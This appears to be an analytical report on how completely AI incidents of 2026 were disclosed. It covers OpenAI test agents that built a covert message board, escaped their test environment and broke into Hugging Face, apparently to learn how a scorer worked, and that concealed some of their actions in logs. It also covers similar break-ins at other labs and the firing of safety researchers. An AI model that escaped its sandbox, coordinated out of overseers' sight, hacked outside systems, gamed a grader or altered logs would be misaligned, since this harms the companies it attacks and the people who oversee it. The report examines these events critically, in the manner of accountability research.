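*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that UK AISI would not get the companies' latest releases either, namely Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models. Neither company had replied by publication. All three models had come out on 22 September and were already on sale, so the useful question was whether UK AISI had tested them before release, which the article did not answer.

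The White House then changed its mind, as The Telegraph reported on 11 October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried Reuters' account, which said that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had immediately responded. This time a named minister confirmed the news within a day. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, as "very confident" that UK AISI would be able to test the latest models. The same article says that Anthropic had not shared "its Mythos model", omitting the version number. Readers could take that to mean UK AISI had never had any Mythos model, but it had published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AI Security Institute) that spring.

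Outsiders could check whether UK AISI had access to a model somewhat more easily than in 2024. The story about Mythos 5.1 took about a week to surface. UK AISI's director then acknowledged the lack of access, and officials confirmed the American request. In 2024, people at UK AISI and a lab would only say privately that a news story was wrong. UK AISI also publishes some of its evaluations, which prove that it had access to those models, but a missing evaluation doesn't show that it lacked access.

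But the improvement came almost entirely from governments. Anthropic had not publicly explained why it withheld Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI declined to comment on the American request. Access also remained voluntary, so outsiders who learned that UK AISI had not tested a model could not tell whether anyone had broken a promise. When asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

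## How complete were the first accounts of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents?

In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Two accounts of the break-in appeared within ten days of its start, and most of what they said was true. But they left out how many agents took part, how much the agents took and how much warning OpenAI had. OpenAI supplied most of this information on 26 August, and outsiders were still adding details in late September.

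### From an unknown attacker to 700 agents

The first account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company reported that an autonomous AI system had got into part of its production infrastructure over a weekend, reached a limited set of internal datasets and obtained several credentials, such as passwords and access keys. It said it had found no tampering with the public models on its site and had told law enforcement. It named no culprit because it didn't know who was responsible.

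Hugging Face had pieced this together from more than 17,000 logged events. The models were OpenAI's own, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for a test. Hugging Face had instead wondered whether the attacker used a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely downloadable one without any. It came closer in saying that the agents seemed to run on software built for security research, and its assurance about public models has held up. But "several" credentials was a considerable understatement, because the agents had collected keys to databases, staff messaging and source code, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services. Hugging Face did warn that it was still assessing the damage.

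On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models had carried out the attack. They were GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sold, and "an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI said the models were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers.

OpenAI identified the culprit and gave a motive, but did not say when the attack took place, how many agents were involved or how much they took. Two of its statements were also misleading. It wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". The team did discover what the agents had done on OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI connected this with the break-in only after comparing findings with Hugging Face. OpenAI also described the test environment as "highly isolated", although one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May.

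People who knew OpenAI well were dissatisfied with its account. Helen Toner, a former director, said the company should share "far more details", according to Fortune (2026). John Schulman, a co-founder who had left, asked for a detailed transcript to learn whether a top-level agent had known about the hacking or whether the agents working under it had drifted from its goals.

Hugging Face published details faster than OpenAI. It released a 23-page report in late July, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with the seven bullet points that OpenAI added to its earlier post. In one bullet, dated and placed above the original text, OpenAI corrected its account by explaining that the "pre-release model" was a research prototype it had never meant to release. In another, it disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and "a few" more during other evaluations.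 This was an early hint that other outside companies were affected, but OpenAI did not name the services.

Two OpenAI employees gave a much fuller account on 5 August at Black Hat, a computer security conference. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a video of the talk. The trouble started in May, during training, when agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving one another messages. By 4 July they were so active that they caused an outage inside OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company cleared the agents' message board, believed it had fixed the problem and resumed its work. The agents had a new board running within days. They also attacked OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, almost a week after their attack on Hugging Face ended.

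The July post gave the impression that one unusually difficult test had gone wrong. The talk later made it clear that the behaviour went back two months and had begun in training.

### What the August reports added

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August moved the start date back again. Its table of events dates the first file that agents are known to have left on the internal service to 20 April, though the main text still begins with an episode on 8 May. According to the report, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level control of a connected group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that these included credentials for the monitoring tool that eventually raised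 the alarm.

The most damaging facts added to the first accounts were two missed warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others getting onto the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which the staff on call traced to agents using an improvised message board during an ExploitGym test. They advised that there was no need to stop the test.

OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The headline on Constantin's article went further, stating that the signals could have prevented the breach, which may well be true but is more than OpenAI conceded. The summary above the article also combined the two warnings, so that OpenAI seemed to have watched models escape in late May and let that evaluation continue. The decision to continue came a month later, and the article itself gave the correct order.

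METR published its investigation the same day. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them found the message board and about 700 joined the attack. METR described a crowd of agents from separate test runs, rather than the top-level agent with helpers that Schulman had pictured. One agent became a coordinator and handed out about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

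METR also revised OpenAI's July explanation of the motive, which was that the agents wanted the test's solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers within hours of setting up the board, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI largely agreed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but still called the search for solutions online a primary driver. The July explanation was therefore partly right. The difference matters somewhat in practice, because an agent that only wants an answer should stop when it has one, and these carried on for days.

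Even METR's account has gaps that outsiders can't fill. Its private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. The agents had also tampered with the evidence. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised some of its actions. All the cases METR saw were small, but an investigator who relies on a lab's logs now has to consider whether the model has altered them.

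Six questions that a policymaker would have wanted answered give a rough measure of completeness: who was responsible, when the trouble started, what the agents took, how many took part, whether the company had had warnings, and who else was affected. The choice of questions is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's post of 21 July answered one of them. By 26 August, 36 days later, OpenAI and METR had given reasonably full answers to five, but the sixth was still open.

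### What outsiders found in September

In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Bielefeld, Germany, found more activity against Hugging Face, dated 13 May. OpenAI's technical report had covered that date briefly, describing an agent that used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a file it needed. Wiedermann-Moeller found that agents had taken over two accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story republished on 17 September, reports that he and other researchers thought this resembled a search for ways to break in. They stressed that they had no evidence of a breach, and neither they nor OpenAI found a link to the July attack.

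OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its report did mention an event that day, but not the second account or the apparent probing. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the report's table, which dates the earliest confirmed file that agents wrote to an outside platform to 26 May. OpenAI did not dispute the new evidence, and said it had privately notified Hugging Face. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, and Sydney Von Arx, who had helped find the German wiki, agreed that the agents were OpenAI's. The activity looks well established, but its purpose is still an inference from the files.

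Wiedermann-Moeller argued that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had caught this behaviour in May. This argument is less convincing than his evidence, because an OpenAI team did notice agents breaking the rules about two weeks after 13 May, and the attack still happened. Detection would have helped only if someone with the power to stop the tests had understood what the team had seen.

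A second group, three people at a start-up called Parse, learned on 11 September that OpenAI agents had tried to use Parse's product in June, and began looking for other traces. According to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which they published with several other researchers on 25 September, they found code from the July attack on a public link-shortening site and decoded more than 80,000 pieces of it. Some pieces contained Hugging Face keys, and the links had stayed online for over two months.

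Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched what it had found in its own investigation, and said it had revoked the keys in July. It had not known about this list of links. The investigators wrote that none of their details had been public before. That is somewhat overstated, because OpenAI had already reported that agents got into Hugging Face's staff messaging system. The investigators' main contribution was the dataset, since outsiders had previously had few raw records for checking what OpenAI and METR had written about the attack.

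### Did OpenAI take ten days to tell Hugging Face?

*OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026), published on 24 July, relayed a report that made OpenAI look secretive. OpenAI says it connected its agents with the break-in only on 20 July and told Hugging Face that day. Both accounts can be true because the delay is measured from a different starting point in each.

The press counted from 11 July, when the intrusion began. OpenAI made its public admission ten days later, on 21 July. By OpenAI's dates, Hugging Face had learned who attacked it the day before, after nine days, which is also the figure in Security Affairs' summary of *Reuters*. Counting from 11 July measures how long Hugging Face went without knowing who had attacked it. That is the important number for a victim trying to contain an attack, whether the attacker's owner was hiding something or hadn't noticed.

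OpenAI counts from when its staff recognised what had happened, so its figures measure how long the company kept the information to itself. By its account, this was less than a day for Hugging Face and one day for the public. The phrase "took ten days to tell" blurs the two measures, because it usually implies that whoever did the telling knew all along.

No outsider has verified the date of 20 July, which was outside METR's scope, but some decent indirect evidence supports it. Unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's notice of 16 July. Hugging Face took part in the exchange on 20 July and could have contradicted OpenAI's version, though by then the two companies were cooperating closely. The best evidence is OpenAI's embarrassing enquiry of 17 July (16 July according to the Black Hat talk), when it asked Hugging Face, as a customer,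 whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. If OpenAI had known its agent was responsible, it would have had little reason to draw attention to itself like that.

OpenAI then found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored, and wrote again on 20 July to get them cancelled. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had stolen them. The companies had been in touch on 17 July, though neither knew then why it mattered. This corrects an early Security Affairs report that they had not spoken about the break-in until about 20 July.

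The short knowledge lag applies only to the break-in itself. The earlier events look very different.

| What the public learned | Event | Staff recognised it | Public | Event lag | Knowledge lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 16 July | 5 days | A few days at most |
| The agents were OpenAI's | 11 July | OpenAI, 20 July | 21 July | 10 days | 1 day |
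| Agents had been using a secret message board | 12 May | OpenAI, late May | 5 August | 85 days | About 10 weeks |
| Staff answered an alert and let the test continue | 27 June | OpenAI, 27 June | 26 August | 60 days | 60 days |
| An agent used a Hugging Face user's credential | 13 May | Unknown | 26 August | 105 days | Unknown |
| Agents probed Hugging Face through two accounts | 13 May | Unknown | 17 September | 127 days | Unknown |

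The third row counts, as before, from when staff first recognised the behaviour. This is fairer than counting from when leaders understood the problem, which would shorten the recorded delay for a company with poor internal communication. OpenAI would presumably object that the team in May saw only part of the behaviour, and that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board. The earlier date does make OpenAI look worse than it would if the question were only about deliberate concealment.

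Reuters reported early on, in a story carried by CTech, that "at least a week" passed between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's realisation. That was correct as a minimum, but the gap was nearly eight weeks if counted from the late-May observation.

### The other cases of 2026

Within about two months of OpenAI's admission, the public learned of similar cases at three other companies and of several more at OpenAI. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, covers most of them. The table shows who disclosed each case and what had happened just before.

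| Case | Event | Who disclosed it, and when | What came before | Scale and harm | Event lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude | Date not established | Anthropic, from 30 July | OpenAI's admission nine days earlier | Break-ins at three outside organisations, later four incidents | Unknown |
| Meta | Date not established | Meta, early August | Anthropic's disclosure a week earlier | Break-in at one company | Unknown |
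| Google's Gemini | May | Google, September | An inquiry from The Wall Street Journal | Break-ins at three companies | At least 3 months |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | May | Reuters, 4 September; OpenAI confirmed it afterwards | Two outside researchers found it | More than 15,000 edits to a dormant site | 3 to 4 months |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | News reports by 12 September | Von Arx's group found it | Attack on a service that distributes software | 104 to 134 days |
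| US government websites (OpenAI) | Date not established | OpenAI and the research lab Transluce, on the same day in September | OpenAI's review and Transluce's own work | Public data read; one attempted hack, which failed | Unknown |

*OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* (Moon, 2026) gives only the month of the RubyGems attack, May, so the attack's event lag is a range. Such break-ins are a minority of the incidents evaluators have recorded. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

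Anthropic has the best record in the table because, as far as anyone has shown, it disclosed the break-ins before any reporter or outside researcher found them. It probably went looking because of what had happened at OpenAI. Its first account was also incomplete. It covered three organisations, and by 9 September the company had disclosed four incidents, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). That count excludes a separate case reported by British government testers. Anthropic assessed its own models and judged their behaviour reckless, but found no attempt at concealment.

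OpenAI and Transluce gave very different impressions of what AI agents did on government websites, though their accounts could both be accurate. OpenAI announced that its agents had interacted with several sites in unexpected ways. It said they had read public information from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and that it had found no sign of a compromise. Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement, but someone who read only that statement would have thought the agents had just been overzealous in their research. It is unclear whether OpenAI knew about the attempted hack when it wrote the announcement.

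Every calculable event lag in the table is at least three months, while the public heard about the Hugging Face break-in after five days. The Hugging Face attack was much larger, which must have made it easier to notice. Hugging Face also had a security team and automated monitoring, and it was willing to publish before it knew who was to blame. If the agents had put all their effort into sites like the dormant wiki, which nobody was watching, the public might have learned nothing in July.

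### The companies' reasons for the delays

OpenAI's main explanation for July is that it didn't know. People familiar with its testing told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once, each producing too much data for staff to follow in real time. This is plausible and explains why agents could spend days inside another company's systems unnoticed, but it doesn't account for the alert of 27 June, when the monitoring worked and the people on call found the message board.

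OpenAI's second explanation is that the leaders who dealt with the outage on 5 July did not know the board existed or realise the significance of the agents' messages. So a team had seen the behaviour in May and the staff on call had seen it in June, but the people in charge in July apparently had not heard from either. The admission is credible because it reflects badly on OpenAI. But it is less damaging than the alternative, that leaders knew and carried on, and only internal messages could rule that out. California's lawsuit against the company may make some of those messages public.

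OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing so little in July, saying it wanted to finish its investigation first. METR's experience partly supports this. Its researchers planned a single two-day visit but made three visits, partly because the first sets of data were incomplete. Until the third visit, they thought a name that appeared all over the message board referred to a stage in a project, when it belonged to an agent. A detailed account of the agents' motives published in July would probably have contained errors. But OpenAI didn't need weeks of analysis to establish that an alert had gone off on 27 June and that staff had let the test continue. It could have published that date as soon as it found the record, and corrected the rest later.

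The evidence is mixed on what OpenAI knew about the cases that outsiders found. Two people familiar with the RubyGems attack told Reuters that employees realised their AI was responsible only after Von Arx's group had found it. If so, the knowledge lag was very short and the failure was in monitoring. Reuters' sources on the wiki case said OpenAI had known about it for weeks. Both claims come from unnamed people, and both could be true, since a company can know about one incident and miss another from the same month. OpenAI's general response is that it is sharing what it learns as its review continues, which fits the RubyGems case better than the wiki case. Australia's prime minister, who had to announce one intrusion himself, also complained that the company had been too slow to reveal it.

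The same contractor, a start-up called Irregular, ran the tests for Meta, Google and Anthropic. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" during Irregular's testing for letting its model onto the internet, and Irregular said this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. That explains the break-in. Because Meta's disclosure came so soon after Anthropic's, it seems unlikely that Meta stayed silent for long, unless it already knew before Anthropic's disclosure.

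Google's delay is harder to excuse. Its model broke into three companies in May, guessing passwords in one case and finding credentials in a public repository in the other two. After Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July, any client of Irregular had an obvious reason to check its own tests. Google confirmed its cases only in September, when The Wall Street Journal asked. If Google had known since May, it kept quiet for at least three months. If it found out while checking in August, it may have known for only a few weeks and spent some of that time informing the three companies. Knowing when Irregular first told Google would largely settle the question, but neither company has made that date public.

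## What happens to insiders who speak, and what do they leave unsaid?

Somebody at Google presumably knows when Irregular first told the company about the break-ins of May 2026. The date would be of no use to competitors, but an employee who published it would probably break a confidentiality agreement and could lose their job. Since 2024, OpenAI alone has fired at least five people who had worked on safety, three of them in October 2026, over alleged leaks or mishandling of information.

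### What speaking can cost

Lab employees promise confidentiality when they join and remain bound by that promise after they leave. Anyone who is dismissed normally loses their unvested equity. OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism in 2024 but left the confidentiality duty and the risk of losing equity in place. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, credited the company for the change but wrote that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

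Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a researcher with a reputation for leaking has few other places to work on them. A safety researcher may also stay quiet out of loyalty to colleagues, or because they think they can do more good by staying in the meetings than through one news story.

The details that would make a warning convincing can also be dangerous to publish. An exact account of how agents got past a monitor could help other people's agents do the same, and a description of a more efficient design could speed up the race the insider is worried about. A conscientious insider might leave out such details even if no lawyer had asked them to.

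Going to the company's own board can also be risky, if Leopold Aschenbrenner's account is right. Aschenbrenner, the superalignment researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, had written a memo about protecting model weights and algorithmic secrets from spies. He shared it with the directors after a major security incident and, he said, human resources officially warned him for doing so. The main official reason for his later dismissal was a different document, which he had sent to outside researchers six months earlier and described as a harmless brainstorm. But he said OpenAI told him that the security memo was why it was firing him instead of just warning him. TheZvi had seen no denial of this, which is weak support for a one-sided account of a private meeting. OpenAI fired a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks at the same time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires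 two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

### The Right to Warn letter

Two months later, thirteen people signed the Right to Warn letter. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of vested equity for making it;
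2. a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
3. a culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
4. no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most contentious. Employees would decide for themselves whether the other processes had failed and whether a secret was important enough to publish. If they were wrong, nobody could take the secret back. Managers might also respond by keeping safety staff out of sensitive discussions, so the people most likely to notice a danger would know less. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) support legal protections but likewise warn that a law that is too broad could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors.

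The signatories partly anticipated this objection by accepting that staff should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed. The objection is therefore stronger where a company has built such a process.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. Both were internal, so neither was the independent body the signatories had asked for. Board members and OpenAI's safety leaders led the committee, so an employee with a complaint about the leadership would have had some reason to hesitate.

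### The firings of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The first version of the article named nobody, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026), but the newspaper soon identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, citing anonymous sources. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" but did not say what the information was or who had received it. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that attempts to reach the three had failed, so for a week the public had only the company's account and the Journal's anonymous sources.

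All three had recently spoken in public about the dangers of AI. On 10 September Balesni wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone above ten per cent. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so. His post shows that OpenAI tolerated open criticism from its staff in September, and also that one of the people it fired three weeks later was an open critic.

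On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. In it they denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about the technique behind the Astra model, and denied any wrongdoing in their contacts with METR. They wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". They also asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and to keep its commitment to bring outside safety auditors into the company. In separate posts, each described what OpenAI had told them. The table draws on Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*; ABC News (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*; and Koch (2026), *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*.

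| | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Balesni | The same investigation; commitments between companies to keep AI reasoning readable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing material |
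| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and never removed it, though she had asked; she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes |

If these accounts are right, the Journal's first report was incomplete, because it gave one explanation for all three firings when Wang's had nothing to do with an outside organisation.

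OpenAI said on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a "significant breach of trust", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. Most people would not describe a private conversation with an evaluator as "speaking out", so OpenAI's statement and Korbak's account could both be true.

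On 22 October, the Journal reported that OpenAI had started looking for a leak after the article about Astra, whose design was said to improve performance but make its reasoning harder for people to see. In September, security staff called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, on the encrypted app Signal. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) adds that the company suspected them of passing him details of its model designs. OpenAI regarded Signal as unapproved but said its use was not the sole reason for the firings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

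OpenAI has not publicly shown that any secret reached anyone who shouldn't have had it. If the chats were about work and the rules clearly barred Signal, some of the three broke a rule, but that is a much smaller offence than leaking a design. Disappearing messages look suspicious, but people who work on security commonly use them for privacy. Here they hurt everybody, because the deleted messages might have cleared the researchers. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish its evidence, since it concerns personnel and perhaps real secrets, but it could still say which rule each person broke.

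The dismissals are confirmed, but almost everything about the reasons is disputed, and the researchers haven't proved their explanation either. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, which is a claim about motive. Korbak says he was given his reason only verbally, so there may be no document that could confirm it. The best evidence of a pretext would be that employees who had nothing to do with safety used Signal for work or opened the wrong email and kept their jobs, but only OpenAI has those records.

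### Contact with outside evaluators

Evaluators depend on people like Korbak. When the first data OpenAI gave METR were incomplete, someone inside had to know what was missing. METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks that summer testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found vulnerabilities in the historical version they examined. OpenAI told METR it had patched those affecting the system in use, but METR said it had not evaluated that claim. An employee who worked on the patches could quickly help an evaluator judge it.

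A lab does need rules for such conversations. METR had access on agreed terms, and an employee who privately sends it something outside those terms undermines the agreement, however good the motive. A written rule that all contact must go through a particular channel would hinder evaluators very little. An unexplained firing hinders them more, because employees who don't know what was forbidden have to avoid anything that might be. They may answer only the exact questions an evaluator asks.

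It is not known whether this has happened. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or narrow METR's access. They probably still hear from people inside, but they have an interest in the claim, and nobody has surveyed the staff. The timing looks bad for OpenAI. On 12 September Altman had called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea, and two days before the firings the company's president had signed a White House accord that included a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch and two co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, emphasise this contrast, but it holds only if contact with evaluators was the real reason for the firings, which is contested. By 23 October OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Those contracts could undo much of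 the damage if they set out what staff may tell an assessor without asking permission.

### Resignations and what they leave out

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had 104 million views by the next day, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026).

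Coxon's resignation is the only part of that opening an outsider could quickly check. "Responsibly" and "gambling" are judgements, which deserve some weight because he had worked on the models at both companies and gave up a valuable job. But a pretraining researcher sees how fast models are improving and may see much less of the safeguards. Readers also can't tell which of his conclusions rest on something he saw and which on arguments available to everyone.

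*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. His reply was more informative than the resignation because he was senior and still worked there. His remark about the plan was also close to a factual claim, which Anthropic could have refuted by producing a plan. The absence of any denial of Coxon's charge from Anthropic staff, which Hopkins emphasizes, proves little because a company can hardly issue a factual denial of an opinion.

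David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Robinson was unusually well placed to know what went into those reports and what stayed out. A dated example of any result that OpenAI left out would be more useful to a regulator than the word "broken", but also much more likely to breach his confidentiality terms.

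Departing employees are thus safest when they say the things that are hardest to check. Policymakers can still use their statements to decide which companies to question and whom to call as a witness, because people may reveal when legally compelled what they wouldn't volunteer in a post, as Murati did in her testimony about Altman.

### Evidence beyond single cases

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders, found more than 70 cases at AI and technology companies. By March 2026 it had published studies of 22, six named and sixteen anonymous. Four of the six named people first raised their concerns inside the company. AIWI lists the other two, Kokotajlo and Facebook's Frances Haugen, as having gone outside. All six named cases had some effect on the company. The outcomes for the insiders varied. Shane Jones, who complained about violent images from Microsoft's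 image generator, still works at Microsoft, while Lukasz Krupski has been in dispute with Tesla since 2021 and has won two legal cases.

AIWI's finding that every case had an impact is only weak evidence that speaking up works. AIWI counts increased public scrutiny as an impact, so almost any case famous enough to be studied would qualify. An employee who complained, got nowhere and gave up would not appear in the sample. The named cases also go back to 2018, and several concern products quite unlike today's most advanced models.

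The sixteen anonymous cases, from March 2025 to February 2026, come from public reports, though they sound like confidential testimony. Six concern OpenAI, five concern xAI, and one is about the leaked Meta chatbot rules. The cases are a useful index to the press coverage, but they don't independently confirm it, and AIWI did not ask the companies for their side. One finding is that OpenAI had reportedly built a tool that used internal Slack messages and email to work out which employees had access to leaked information. If staff know about such a tool, it will deter leaks whether or not it works well.

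There is less evidence on whether employees trust the official channels. In interviews with current and former staff of leading labs, many said they did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about it, and another expected that using it would bring subtle consequences rather than dismissal. The interviews show that some staff distrust the system but not how many, because the interviewers, who campaign for whistleblowers, gave no sample size with these findings, and people willing to talk to them are probably more worried than average. A short anonymous survey at each lab, with the response rate published, would measure the distrust better than another dozen interviews. In mid-2025 only one of six leading companies, OpenAI, had published its whistleblowing policy, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the distrust was deserved.

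### What the law protects

Most whistleblower law was written for people who report crimes, and much of what worries lab employees is legal. Bullock and Arnold give the example of a company whose tests show that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to defeat, misdescribes the results in public and releases the model. It is unclear whether that breaks any law, so when they wrote in June 2025, an employee fired for telling a government agency might have had no remedy. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has narrowed this gap and also imposes reporting duties on the companies.

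| | Who is protected | Whom they may tell | About what | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can investigate | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Other staff, contractors, smaller harms, the press and outside evaluators |
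| California's general statute | Employees in any job | Government bodies, and managers or colleagues who can investigate | Violations of law | Dangers that break no law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced in Congress in 2025 | Current and former employees | Government officials, or people inside the company | Substantial and specific dangers, security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a model, and violations of law | Speculative future harms, the press and watchdog groups |
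| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | The company, the authorities and, under conditions, the public | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Dangers that break none of those laws |

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. No one has shown that the Hugging Face break-in came close to that. To qualify for protection, an OpenAI employee who had reported the ignored alert of 27 June would have had to argue that it pointed to something much worse, or that the company had breached another part of the act. A pretraining researcher like Coxon might not count as a protected employee.

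The federal bill would cover more people and make any contract that waives its protections unenforceable. OpenAI's 2024 promise not to enforce its exit agreements left other labs free to write similar ones. Without such a law, federal protection depends on what a whistleblower reports. Someone who reports that a lab misled its investors can use the Securities and Exchange Commission's well-established whistleblower programme, which had paid out more than $2.2 billion by mid-2025, but there is no comparable federal programme for reporting a dangerous model.

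Only the EU directive protects some workers who go public. It does so if the authorities have failed to act in time, if the danger to the public is imminent, or if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation. This comes closest to the fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter, and it partly answers the objection to that principle, because a court can later check whether the conditions were met. But the directive requires a suspected breach of law, and it is of little use to the many lab employees who work in California. None of these laws protects an engineer in San Francisco who gives METR information that OpenAI didn't want it to have.

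## How often are errors corrected, and how much never surfaces?

When an insider misremembers something or a reporter misunderstands it, the mistake stands unless somebody notices it and persuades the publisher to fix it. Research suggests that American newspapers hardly ever correct their mistakes.

### Errors in ordinary newspapers

Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon and a former reporter, ran the largest studies. His team clipped local stories from the news, business and lifestyle pages, usually 400 per paper. They sent each story to a person in it who had first-hand knowledge of the events, with a questionnaire about what the story had got wrong and how serious each error was. According to Newswatch's *New revelation* (2007), the researchers mailed nothing until they had collected a paper's whole sample, so that reporters wouldn't learn of the study and take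 extra care.

*News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that sources returned 3,287 questionnaires about stories in 14 American papers and found a factual error in 48% of the stories. Misquotations were the most common kind, followed by wrong headlines. Including complaints about things such as emphasis raises the share to 61%. In a table of eight results since 1936 that Jonathan Stray reproduces from Maier's work, the share ranges from 41% to this 61%.

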